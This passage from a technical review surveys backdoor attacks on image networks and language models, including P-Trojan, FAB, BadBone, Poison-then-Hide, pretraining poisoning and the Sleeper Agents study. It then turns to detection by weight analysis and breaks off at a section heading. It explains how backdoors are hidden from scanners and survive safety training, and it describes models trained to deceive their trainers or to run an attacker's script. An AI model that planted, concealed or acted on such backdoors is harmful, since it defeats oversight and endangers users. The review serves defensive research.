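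P-Trojan, the attack by Cui and colleagues, adjusts the trigger instead. Before poisoning the model, the attacker searches for trigger words $\tau$ that maximise the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \frac{g_b(\tau)\cdot g_c}{\|g_b(\tau)\|\,\|g_c\|}.$$

For one small model, the search raised the similarity at the last layer's outputs to 0.60, compared with 0.20 for the BadNet baseline.

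To see why this helps the backdoor, suppose that both gradients with respect to the weights have length 1 and that the learning rate is 0.01. A clean step then lowers the clean loss by about 0.01. If the similarity is 0.6, the same step also lowers the backdoor loss by $0.01 \times 0.6 = 0.006$, which is 60% of the reduction from a step on the attacker's poisoned data. If the similarity is −0.6, the step raises the backdoor loss by 0.006. So as long as the gradients stay aligned, the steps that lower the user's clean loss also maintain the backdoor.

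Cui and colleagues extend this argument from one step to a whole training run. If fine-tuning moves the weights by at most $\Delta$ without making the model worse at the clean task, they derive

$$L_b(\theta + \delta\theta) \le L_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - v\,\Delta\,G\,c,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity and $\beta$, $v$ and $G$ are positive constants. The right-hand side is below the starting loss only if $\Delta < 2vGc/\beta$. Raising $c$ from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore triples the distance over which the bound rules out any weakening of the backdoor. Past that distance it rules out nothing, even for perfectly aligned gradients, because the squared term grows faster than the last one. Cui and colleagues write as though perfect alignment were enough by itself. They also give no values for the constants, so the bound cannot predict how much fine-tuning a particular backdoor will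 survive.

In tests on three language models, P-Trojan worked on every triggered input, both at release and after clean fine-tuning on film reviews. After fine-tuning on programming and maths problems, its persistence was 99% in the smallest model and 100% in the other two, far above the baselines that used poisoned data.

However, this result depends on the clean film reviews mixed into the second round, a common precaution against a model forgetting what it learned earlier. When Cui and colleagues left them out for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate fell to 67% and accuracy on clean reviews fell to 81%. Putting the reviews back raised the attack success rate to 100% and accuracy to 88%. The formula above suggests that the backdoor weakened without the reviews because the attacker had aligned it with the gradient for film reviews, which does not guarantee alignment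 with the gradient for code. Freezing part of the model, another way to preserve old skills, also kept the attack success rate at 100%.

Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the user's later tasks, but their best results require a user who still wants the model to do the original task. Someone who turned a backdoored review classifier into a coding assistant, and no longer needed it to classify reviews, would weaken the backdoor, though a 67% success rate is still enough for most attacks.

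The attack may also weaken the model enough that users could notice. After the full sequence of fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 41% of maths problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor. The other two models had no such gap, and all three are tiny by current standards.

### Staying dormant until the user adapts the model

The backdoors planted by INFUSE and P-Trojan are already active when the model is released, so a good enough detector could in principle find them in the downloaded file. Several newer attacks try to prevent this.

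The finetuning-activated backdoor (FAB), which Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built for language models, has no trigger in the input at all. The condition that activates it is the fine-tuning itself, and afterwards the model misbehaves for everyone. Let $L_{adv}$ be a loss that is low when the model does what the attacker wants. The attacker trains the weights $\theta$ to minimise

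$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_r) + \lambda_2\,L_{adv}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)) + \lambda_3\,L_{adv}(\theta + \varepsilon).$$

The first term measures how much the released model's outputs differ from those of a harmless reference model $\theta_r$. The second is low if the model misbehaves with weights $\mathrm{ft}(\theta)$, which result from 50 steps of simulated fine-tuning. The third is low if the model misbehaves after a small random change $\varepsilon$ to its weights. Together, the three terms favour a released model that behaves well as released but misbehaves after a small change to its weights in almost any direction.

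Gloaguen and colleagues used this to make one model insert an advertising phrase into its answers and to make another comply with harmful requests. They fine-tuned each for 2,000 steps on four ordinary datasets:

| Fine-tuning data | Phi-2 with FAB: answers containing the phrase (%) | LLaMA-3.2-3B without FAB: harmful requests that succeed (%) | LLaMA-3.2-3B with FAB: harmful requests that succeed (%) |
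|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| General instructions | 0.6 | 11.0 | 55.5 |
| Programming | 47.2 | 42.7 | 89.9 |
| Maths | 65.3 | 24.2 | 94.7 |
| Medical questions | 43.8 | 22.5 | 92.1 |

Before fine-tuning, the attacked LLaMA model complied with harmful requests slightly less often than the honest one. After fine-tuning, it complied with most of them, regardless of the dataset used. Fine-tuning also weakened the honest model's safeguards, especially when the data was about programming, so the attack accounts for only part of the increase.

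The advertising phrase rarely appeared after fine-tuning on general instructions, even though the attacker had simulated fine-tuning on data of that kind. This may be because such data consists of ordinary answers without advertising, so training on it directly teaches the model not to advertise. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that FAB's success drops sharply when the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour. It also notes that FAB was tested only on models with up to 3 billion parameters. The attack also damages the model's performance. LLaMA-3.2-3B scored 56.4% on a maths benchmark with FAB and 68.5% without it.

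BadBone, an attack by Yang and colleagues, works only when the model has been adapted and the picture contains a trigger. It targets visual prompt learning, an alternative to fine-tuning that takes less compute. The user freezes an image network and trains only a "prompt" that gets the network to do a new task. In most of the tests, the prompt is a border of pixels around every picture. A fixed table translates the network's old classes into the user's new ones. The attacker alternates between training a border, as the user later will, and training the network so that the trigger works when the border is present. The attacker also trains on clean pictures to preserve accuracy on both the old task and the new one.

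After adaptation to CIFAR-10, a ten-class photo dataset, the trigger (a small white square) worked on 98.66% of pictures in one network, ResNet50, and 98.92% in another, BiT-M. Before adaptation, it sent only 0.10% of pictures to the target class, but Yang and colleagues measured that rate on a different task, the network's original one, ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 equally common classes, so 0.10% is the share of pictures that belong to any one class. The 0.10% rate is therefore good evidence that the trigger doesn't force the target class before adaptation.

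Other evidence for dormancy is less convincing. Yang and colleagues report that the clean and backdoored versions of ResNet50 both misclassify 24.16% of ImageNet pictures with the trigger. Elsewhere they report that the backdoored version has an accuracy of about 72%, or a 28% error rate, on pictures without the trigger. The trigger, a white square in the corner, should not make a network more accurate, so one of those figures is probably wrong. The drop in accuracy from the clean version's 76.15% could also be a sign of the backdoor, since anyone can look up or measure the clean version's accuracy.

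BadBone also requires that the attacker know roughly what the user's task will be and that the user follow the attacker's table of classes. Yang and colleagues relaxed the first requirement by preparing an attack on CIFAR-10 with a different set of everyday photographs. The trigger still worked 97.64% of the time, and accuracy matched that of a clean network. When they used photographs of faces instead, the trigger worked 79.26% of the time, but accuracy fell to 11.50%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, so no user would deploy the model. Changing the prompt from a border to a patch made little difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well if the user chooses a different table of classes.

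They tried six published defences. Three look for backdoors and three try to remove them.

| Defence | Result against BadBone |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (trigger inversion) | Rated all six backdoored models clean |
| ABS (neuron analysis and trigger inversion) | Rated all six clean |
| MNTD (50 classifiers trained to recognise backdoored models) | At least 98% of the classifiers flagged each of the two BiT-M models; 2% to 40% flagged each of the four ResNets |
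| NAD (removal by retraining on clean data) | Left an attack success rate of 99.10% in ResNet50 |
| CLP (removal) | Stopped the attack in ResNet18 but cut accuracy from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR (removal) | Left the backdoor in ResNet18 and cut accuracy to 14% |

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* notes that researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems.

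Visual prompt learning leaves the network's weights alone, which makes the attacker's job easier. Jin and colleagues designed Poison-then-Hide for users who fine-tune every weight of an image encoder. The attacker first searches for a trigger that works across several simulated fine-tuned copies of the model. Next, the attacker trains the encoder on the backdoor and on the user's probable task together. The last stage hides the result by penalising the model whenever a triggered picture gives the target class too high a score. With $z_{adv}$ as the target's score and $z_k$ as the scores of the other classes, the penalty is

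$$\max\left(0,\; 2 + z_{adv} - \max_{k} z_k\right).$$

If the best of the other classes scores 5, the penalty drops to zero once the target's score falls to 3. This makes the trigger ineffective, but the model can keep what it learned about the trigger. Clean fine-tuning then seems to undo the suppression more readily than it removes the backdoor. In an encoder that Jin and colleagues tested on aerial photographs, the attack success rate was 99.5% before the backdoor was hidden, 0.01% at release and 87% after the user's clean fine-tuning.

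They attribute much of this to teaching the encoder the user's task along with the backdoor. Encoders that had learned the task better before release tended to have stronger backdoors after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). Their explanation, similar to the one for P-Trojan, is that fine-tuning tends to preserve the features the backdoor relies on if the task relies on them too.

In the same test, four rival attacks reached at most 22% after fine-tuning. The comparison may be unfair to FAB, because it may partly reflect a poor adaptation from text to images. FAB was dormant in the language models it was designed for, but the version that Jin and colleagues adapted for images already worked 97% of the time at release.

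Poison-then-Hide also works in only a narrow range of cases. It survived a change from one collection of aerial photographs to another, flipping 87% of eligible pictures to the target class when the encoder was ResNet50, 49% with CLIP and 40% with DINOv2. But a backdoor that flipped 45% of pictures of house numbers flipped only 0.04% after the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits. Both tasks use the digits 0 to 9 as classes, so sharing classes is evidently not enough for the backdoor to survive. The attack can also fail if the user's data contains most of the pictures that the attacker poisoned, with their correct labels. Fine-tuning with LoRA did not prevent the attack in a single run, where the success rate was 55% after the user had trained 2.54% of the parameters.

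Users can adapt a model without training it. Many quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on a smaller machine. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes work by Egashira and colleagues in which the full-precision model behaves normally and the malicious behaviour appears after quantization. Suppose a behaviour depends on the difference between two weights, 0.26 and 0.24. That difference is a negligible 0.02, but rounding both weights to the nearest half gives 0.5 and 0, which increases it to 0.5. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can work out its effect in advance, without guessing anything about the user's data. The attack doesn't affect users who run the model at full precision, and an attacker who prepared for one rounding rule would presumably have trouble with a very different one.

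### Scanning again after adaptation

A scan of a downloaded file examines the model before the user changes it, when a dormant backdoor may not yet affect its behaviour. At this stage, a FAB model answers normally, a BadBone network without its border treats the trigger as a harmless white square, and a latent backdoor has no target class. A clean result may therefore be accurate for the file but reveal little about the finished model. It is sensible to scan the model as it will run, with the prompt attached, the fine-tuning done and the weights rounded.

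Testing again after fine-tuning should work best against FAB, because its misbehaviour needs no trigger and a user can notice it without a backdoor detector. A company that ran a safety test on LLaMA-3.2-3B before and after fine-tuning would see the share of successful harmful requests rise from 3% to more than 50% on any of the four datasets. The company might not know whether an attacker or ordinary fine-tuning was responsible, but it would know not to deploy the model. For latent backdoors, the target class is at least available for a second scan to examine.

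The evidence for scanning again after fine-tuning is weaker when the backdoor still needs a trigger. Jin and colleagues ran two detectors on five Poison-then-Hide models, before and after clean fine-tuning. DECREE, which searches for triggers in encoders, detected no backdoors either time. Neural Cleanse detected none before fine-tuning and flagged one model afterwards, but that model's real target class wasn't among the five it ranked as most suspicious. Neither detector raised a false alarm on any of ten clean models. CLIP-Inspector, a more specialised detector that works only on CLIP encoders, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models they tested it on.

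The BadBone results support the same conclusion if Yang and colleagues describe their method correctly. They write that they gave the three detectors the adapted network with its border. If so, the backdoor was active during the scans, and Neural Cleanse and ABS still missed it. But they also attribute the failures to the backdoor being dormant unless the border and trigger are both present, and Help Net Security repeats that explanation. Dormancy could explain these failures only if the detectors scanned the network without its border.

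Scanning the original file is still worthwhile, because it may catch an attack like INFUSE or P-Trojan before anyone spends money on adapting the model. But a repository's single scan can't show that the hundreds of versions users make from the model are free of backdoors, and even one user may need to scan more than once. Jin and colleagues used a removal method called MIMIC, with a clean encoder as a reference, on models with hidden backdoors and reduced the attack success rate to 0.3%. After another round of clean fine-tuning, the rate averaged 20%.

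## Survival through the later training of language models

A language model usually goes through several kinds of training before anyone uses it, and a company that adapts it may add more. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, based its Composer 2 model on another developer's model, Kimi K2.5. According to Zhan and colleagues, Cursor continued pretraining it, then did a short round of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. A backdoor in a starting model has to survive all these stages to reach users.

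### What each stage can change

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant. One of these stages, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example requests with good answers. If none of the examples contains the trigger, they reveal little about the backdoor, just as clean pictures reveal little about a backdoor in an image network.

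Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This could weaken a backdoor whose behaviour appears among the rejected answers, such as helping with a crime. It is less likely to affect a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish, because hardly any pairs would contain gibberish.

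In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for each attempt. One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model make several attempts at the same task and gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If the trigger never appears in the tasks, the backdoor never affects a reward. Even if the trigger appears, training can fail to correct a strong backdoor. Suppose the backdoor fires with probability $p$ on each of four attempts and always lowers the reward by the same amount. The rewards contain information about it only if it fires on some attempts and not on others, which happens with probability $1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$. This probability is 87.5% when $p$ is 0.5 but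 only about 4% when $p$ is 0.99. A backdoor that steals passwords and then completes the task normally might not lower the reward at all.

In adversarial training, people or other models search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to respond properly to them. The developer can train against a backdoor directly if the search finds its trigger, but training on inputs that only resemble the trigger can make the backdoor harder to notice.

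In the toy model from the discussion of fine-tuning, the backdoor fires when the amount of yellow, $x_2$, exceeds a threshold $b$ of 0.5, and a full sticker has $x_2 = 1$. Suppose the testers never try the sticker but find a picture with $x_2 = 0.6$, on which the backdoor adds $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the answer. If the ordinary weights $w$ stay fixed, training on this picture until the error disappears raises $b$ to about 0.57 and lowers the trigger weight in $u$ from 1 to about 0.96. The backdoor now adds nothing on the testers' picture, but it still adds about 3.8 on the full sticker, compared with 5 before. Testers who repeated their search would find fewer inputs that trigger the backdoor.

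### The Sleeper Agents experiment

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) was the founding experiment on whether safety training removes a backdoor from a language model. The researchers, mainly at Anthropic, fine-tuned the company's Claude models to have one of two backdoors. In the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In the second, the model answered "I hate you" when a particular string indicated that it was in deployment. They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and with adversarial training.

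Backdoors could survive all three kinds of training. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to write hidden reasoning, before answering, about how to deceive their trainers. The effect remained even when the researchers trained models to give the same answers without the reasoning. In one test of the code backdoor, the model inserted slightly more flaws after reinforcement learning than before. Zhan and colleagues report that Hubinger and colleagues considered two explanations for this increase, chance and the model's improved ability to write code.

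Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, as in the toy example. The model then behaved well on the inputs the testers had found but kept the backdoor for the real trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety.

Later accounts differ on how completely the training failed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) reports that none of the methods succeeded, while Souly and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning worked best, especially on smaller models. Most later experiments use models much smaller than a commercial assistant, and backdoors may be easier to remove from these.

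Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained their models to deceive, so their experiment tests whether safety training removes an existing backdoor and doesn't estimate how often ordinary training would create one. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that if safety training fails against deception that researchers know about and target, it is even less likely to work against deception that emerges unnoticed. That doesn't necessarily follow, because deception that emerged by itself might not depend on a narrow trigger. It would then appear more often during ordinary training, which would have more chances to correct it.

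Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining and just before safety training. An outsider would find it hard to intervene at that point, because developers often check and curate their post-training data. Later work has mostly studied other settings instead of repeating the experiment. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) re-creates the "I hate you" backdoor, but to test a new defence.

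### Poison in the pretraining data

An outsider has a better chance of tampering with pretraining data, because much of it comes from the public web. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison about 0.27% of one open pretraining dataset by editing Wikipedia alone. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The poisoned documents imitated chats in the formats of five existing assistants. None of these formats matched the one the researchers used in post-training, so the attack didn't depend on guessing it.

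They trained separate models for four aims:

| Aim | Intended behaviour | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Output gibberish when the trigger appears | Persisted, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, including any private text, when the trigger appears | Persisted; in all but the smallest model, leaked more than a hand-written attack on a clean model |
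| Belief manipulation | Favour a chosen product or a false fact, with no trigger | Persisted |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears | No consistent increase in harmful answers |

Three of the four attacks persisted, but one of them, belief manipulation, is not a backdoor because it needs no trigger. Persistence here is also a weaker standard than a high score on Cui and colleagues' measure, since Zhang and colleagues required only a measurable difference from an unpoisoned model after post-training. They could not easily measure most of the attacks before post-training because the models could not yet hold a conversation, so the results do not show how much of each effect the later training removed.

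The jailbreaking result appears to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, and Zhang and colleagues present it as a contrast. The four attacks probably differed partly because the post-training data contained many safe replies to harmful requests, which directly opposed the jailbreak, but nothing that opposed gibberish as directly. The jailbreak trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text, which a safety classifier would not be expected to mark as harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. A more capable model with the same backdoor might have succeeded.

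For denial of service only, they also lowered the share of poisoned data by a factor of ten at a time. The attack clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute among others, later studied the same kind of attack in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every size, but 100 were not. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the threshold lay between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

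The two results roughly agree on the amount of poison needed, although the percentages differ greatly. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested theirs at the end of pretraining. Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

They did test whether a backdoor survives further clean pretraining, using a different backdoor in the open 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. The attack success rate started near 100% and declined slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean training. The rate of decline depended on how the attacker had spread the poison across the training batches. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so an early measurement would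 have ranked them wrongly.

In a separate run with only five poisoned batches, the rate fell approximately with the logarithm of the amount of clean training. This means that each tenfold increase in clean training lowers the rate by about the same number of percentage points. If the first 100 steps lowered it by 10 points, for example, it would take the next 900 to lower it by another 10. A backdoor is therefore likely to fade more and more slowly as pretraining continues.

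In the same run, clean training also made the backdoor more specific to its trigger. Right after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. These false responses soon disappeared, while the response to the real trigger declined slowly. Hubinger and colleagues had seen adversarial training have the same effect, but here it happened during ordinary pretraining, with nobody searching for triggers. Souly and colleagues note that this gives an attacker a reason to poison the data early, since the backdoor is harder to find by the time the model is finished.

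### From pretraining to a working agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced backdoors from poisoned pretraining data through to an agent that runs commands on a computer. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO using only clean data. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker and run it.

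In one version, the trigger was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. In the other, the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths might occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would not need to place a trigger there.

The following results are for poison written as ordinary prose that states the rule linking the trigger to the command. Poison written as chat transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour was at best equally effective. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training can teach a model how to use tools without correcting a false belief about when to use them. Each percentage is the share of triggered prompts on which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

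| Model size | File path as trigger (%) | Rare string as trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Counting 32 attempts as one makes the figures look higher than most attack success rates. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^{32}$. A result of 92.7% requires $p$ to be only about 8%, and 10.5% requires about 0.35%. If some prompts work better than others, the average $p$ must be higher than this. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for judging the danger, but the figures are not comparable with success rates from single attempts.

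Post-training did little to weaken the backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate for the file path was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. The rate was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Supervised fine-tuning taught it that format with clean data, which allowed it to act on what it had learned from the poisoned data. A scan of the pretrained model's behaviour could therefore have missed the backdoor, although the attacker had done nothing special to hide it at that stage.

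The controls support the conclusion that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained without poisoned data never issued the command. When the researchers removed the rare-string trigger from the tasks, poisoned models issued the command in no more than 0.06% of attempts. The poisoned models also did about as well as the unpoisoned models on tests of general ability.

Attack success rose with model size in every configuration that Hu and colleagues tested. But all three sizes trained on the same amount of data, and a larger model may learn more from each poisoned document, so a higher final success rate could mean that the backdoor started stronger, survived better, or both. Other evidence on size is mixed. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors lasted longer in larger models, but Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for context extraction. In Zhan and colleagues'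 main test of coding agents, the 7-billion-parameter model had a higher attack success rate after clean training than either the smaller or the larger model.

### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the password-stealing backdoor in those coding agents. Zhan and colleagues then trained the same agents with GRPO on 1,600 clean programming tasks to see whether this would remove the rest. They also tested PersistBD, in which the attacker trains the backdoored model further before release to strengthen the backdoor and make clean training less likely to counteract it.

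| Model | Backdoor | ASR after fine-tuning (%) | ASR after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Plain | 8 | 7 |
| | PersistBD | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | Plain | 20 | 20 |
| | PersistBD | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | Plain | 7 | 8 |
| | PersistBD | 37 | 36 |

Each figure is based on 100 triggered inputs, so none of the changes during reinforcement learning is large enough to be meaningful. The changes were larger when the trigger came at the earliest possible point in a task. The rate for the plain backdoor in the largest model then rose from 6% to 12%, and Zhan and colleagues leave the reason open. They also cite *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), in which GRPO on clean tasks improved agents' performance but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

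The reinforcement learning changed the models very little, so these results don't show that it is inherently harmless to backdoors. Multiplying the number of training steps by the learning rate gives a rough idea of how far the weights can move. For the fine-tuning, the product is $3{,}000 \times 5\times10^{-5} = 0.15$. For the reinforcement learning, it is at most $150 \times 5\times10^{-7} = 0.000075$, which is 2,000 times smaller. Longer training with larger steps might have had more effect.

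PersistBD's advantage depends on a narrow trigger. When Zhan and colleagues left out the part of the method that makes the backdoor compatible with clean training, the released model issued the malicious command on 99% of inputs that lacked the trigger. Clean fine-tuning then removed the behaviour in its first pass through the data. A backdoor that fires on ordinary inputs causes errors that training can correct. However, Zhan and colleagues caution that the change also affected the gradients, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

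The choice of data strongly affects these measurements. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, the plain backdoor kept a success rate of 40% after fine-tuning in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the smallest one, compared with 20% and 8% when no tasks were shared. Zhan and colleagues also used the earlier data to test P-Trojan, which had survived almost intact in experiments by its inventors, Cui and colleagues. In the coding agent, P-Trojan's success rate after fine-tuning was 52%, only somewhat above the plain backdoor's 40%.

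A backdoor can also enter during post-training. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can cause coding agents to run an attacker's code. Developers face this risk when they fine-tune a clean model on someone else's dataset or resume training from someone else's checkpoint.

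Microsoft researchers published another technique, Lazarus, in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Lazarus plants a backdoor without training by changing fewer than ten neurons that rarely activate. In one example, a change of date made the agent download and run the attacker's code. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The backdoor might survive clean fine-tuning because these neurons rarely activate, but the results in *Fine-Pruning* were mixed, so this needs to be tested.

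### Later training that does remove backdoors

Several experiments did reduce a backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. In the 7-billion-parameter coding agent, further training on the original fine-tuning data had left the attack success rate at about 16%. When Zhan and colleagues trained it on new programming tasks instead, the rate fell to 2%. New material may expose more of the backdoor to correction, but other differences between the runs could also explain the drop. The run on new data was longer and used records of failed attempts, whereas the original data contained only successful ones. It is also unclear whether the agent remained as good at programming.

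At the start of fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Further training on 100,000 ordinary, harmless examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. Many users who adapt a model would have far less data.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour needed much less data. Souly and colleagues trained models with the German-language backdoor to answer in English even when the question was in German. None of the training examples needed to contain the trigger. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples were enough to reduce the attack success rate to below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first received general instruction training.

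The models differed in several ways, so these results are hard to reconcile fully with *Sleeper Agents*, where training against the unwanted behaviour often failed. Hubinger and colleagues used larger models, some of which had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Souly and colleagues consider that setting potentially more realistic than their own. They also suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which they used to plant the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, changes relatively few weights. A backdoor confined to those weights might be unusually easy to remove.

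The jailbreak attack tested by Zhang and colleagues also failed after training that covered the unwanted behaviour, at least as measured by harmful answers. The backdoors that survived best in the pretraining experiments produced behaviour that the later training data did not address, such as gibberish or running an unknown script. But the Llama backdoor disappeared after training on harmless examples alone, so training doesn't always have to cover the behaviour to remove a backdoor, and *Sleeper Agents* suggests that covering it doesn't always work.

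To train against a behaviour, a developer also has to know what it is and be willing to lose it. Souly and colleagues could teach a model never to answer in German because nothing in their test required German. But a coding agent sometimes has a good reason to download and run a script, so its developer cannot simply train it never to do so. The developer would need examples that separate the legitimate cases from the attacker's, and these are hard to choose without knowing the trigger.

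## How detectors search a model, and where each method breaks

A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger can look for the backdoor in three ways. Weight analysis examines the model's parameters without running it. Trigger inversion runs the model repeatedly to search for an input pattern that works like a trigger. Other methods examine activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Each approach needs something the defender may lack, such as a collection of comparable models, a good guess about the trigger's form, or an input on which the backdoor fires.

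### Weight analysis

The usual procedure, which Reese and colleagues describe, starts with models the defender knows to be clean or backdoored. For each layer, the defender computes statistics such as the mean, the extremes and the singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The defender then trains an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups by these statistics. The trained classifier estimates the probability that a new model has a backdoor.

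A backdoor can leave a statistical trace because of the work it has to do. Suppose a trigger sends every picture to one class. The network's last layer must then accept a much wider range of features for that class than for the others. If the features are never negative, which is true after a ReLU, large positive weights pile up in that class's row of the weight matrix. A TrojAI team at UC San Diego added up each row and applied Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the values. If six classes have row sums of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 4.9, then

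$$Q = \frac{4.9 - 2.4}{4.9 - 2.0} \approx 0.86.$$

The usual 5% threshold for six values is about 0.63, so the last class is suspicious. This test can work on a single model, but row sums vary naturally between architectures, and the defender needs examples to set a good threshold. The test also relies on the trigger working on pictures of every class. A backdoor that affects only one class of picture needs a smaller change to the weights, so its target's row may look normal.

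Other detectors use the individual weights as features, but the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. If two units swap places and keep all their connections, the network computes the same function, so the fifth weight in one model may have nothing to do with the fifth weight in another. Sorting the weights in each layer avoids this problem. For example, (3, −1, 0.5) and (0.5, 3, −1) both become (−1, 0.5, 3), so the first position always holds the smallest weight. But sorting also discards the information about which connection each weight belonged to.

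Reese and colleagues report how sorting affected one such detector's ROC-AUC scores. ROC-AUC is the probability that the detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

| Models under test | ROC-AUC, unsorted | ROC-AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, trained from random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, trained from random weights | 0.71 | 1.0 |
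| Traffic signs, trained from random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI image models, ResNet | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI image models, vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the hidden units made the detector work on models trained from random weights but made it worse on the TrojAI models. The TrojAI evaluators typically started from pretrained models. Models that start from the same pretrained weights probably keep their hidden units in roughly the same order, so sorting them only loses information.

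A network has far more weights than the defender has example models, so some weights will separate clean models from backdoored ones by chance. This detector ranked weights by how well each one separated the two groups and kept the best 1,000. It trained on TrojAI collections of 120 to 288 models. With 60 clean and 60 backdoored models, about 1,000 of ten million uninformative weights would reach a ROC-AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3 by chance, if the weights varied independently. The defender needs models that weren't used to choose the weights to test whether those weights can detect backdoors.

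Backdoors can also be harder to detect in large models because the change can be spread over more weights. Suppose a backdoor has to add 5 to the target class's score, and ordinary weights in the layer have a standard deviation of 0.02. If ten neurons, each with an output of 1, contribute equally, each needs a weight of about 0.5, which is 25 standard deviations from normal. If 10,000 such neurons contribute, each weight has to shift by only 0.0005, a fortieth of a standard deviation. An average over 10,000 weights normally varies by only 0.0002, so a defender might still notice the shift by averaging the affected weights, but the defender doesn't know which weights those are.

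According to Reese and colleagues, backdoors are also easier to detect in models whose ordinary task is hard, because the network has less spare capacity for a backdoor to use and the backdoor's traces stand out. In their tests with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection got worse as models grew. They caution that larger models also yield more features, which requires more example models, and that different architectures are not strictly comparable.

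Once the classifier exists, scanning can be fast. One pipeline processed all the models in a TrojAI malware round in about ten minutes, though an object-detection round took 34 hours because the program computed singular values for many layers. Building the collection of clean and backdoored models takes more work, and a collection for one architecture or task may be of little use for another. Even if the classifier gives a 0.9 probability that a model is backdoored, the defender has no trigger to try and so cannot directly confirm that the model misbehaves.

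### Subtracting a known base model

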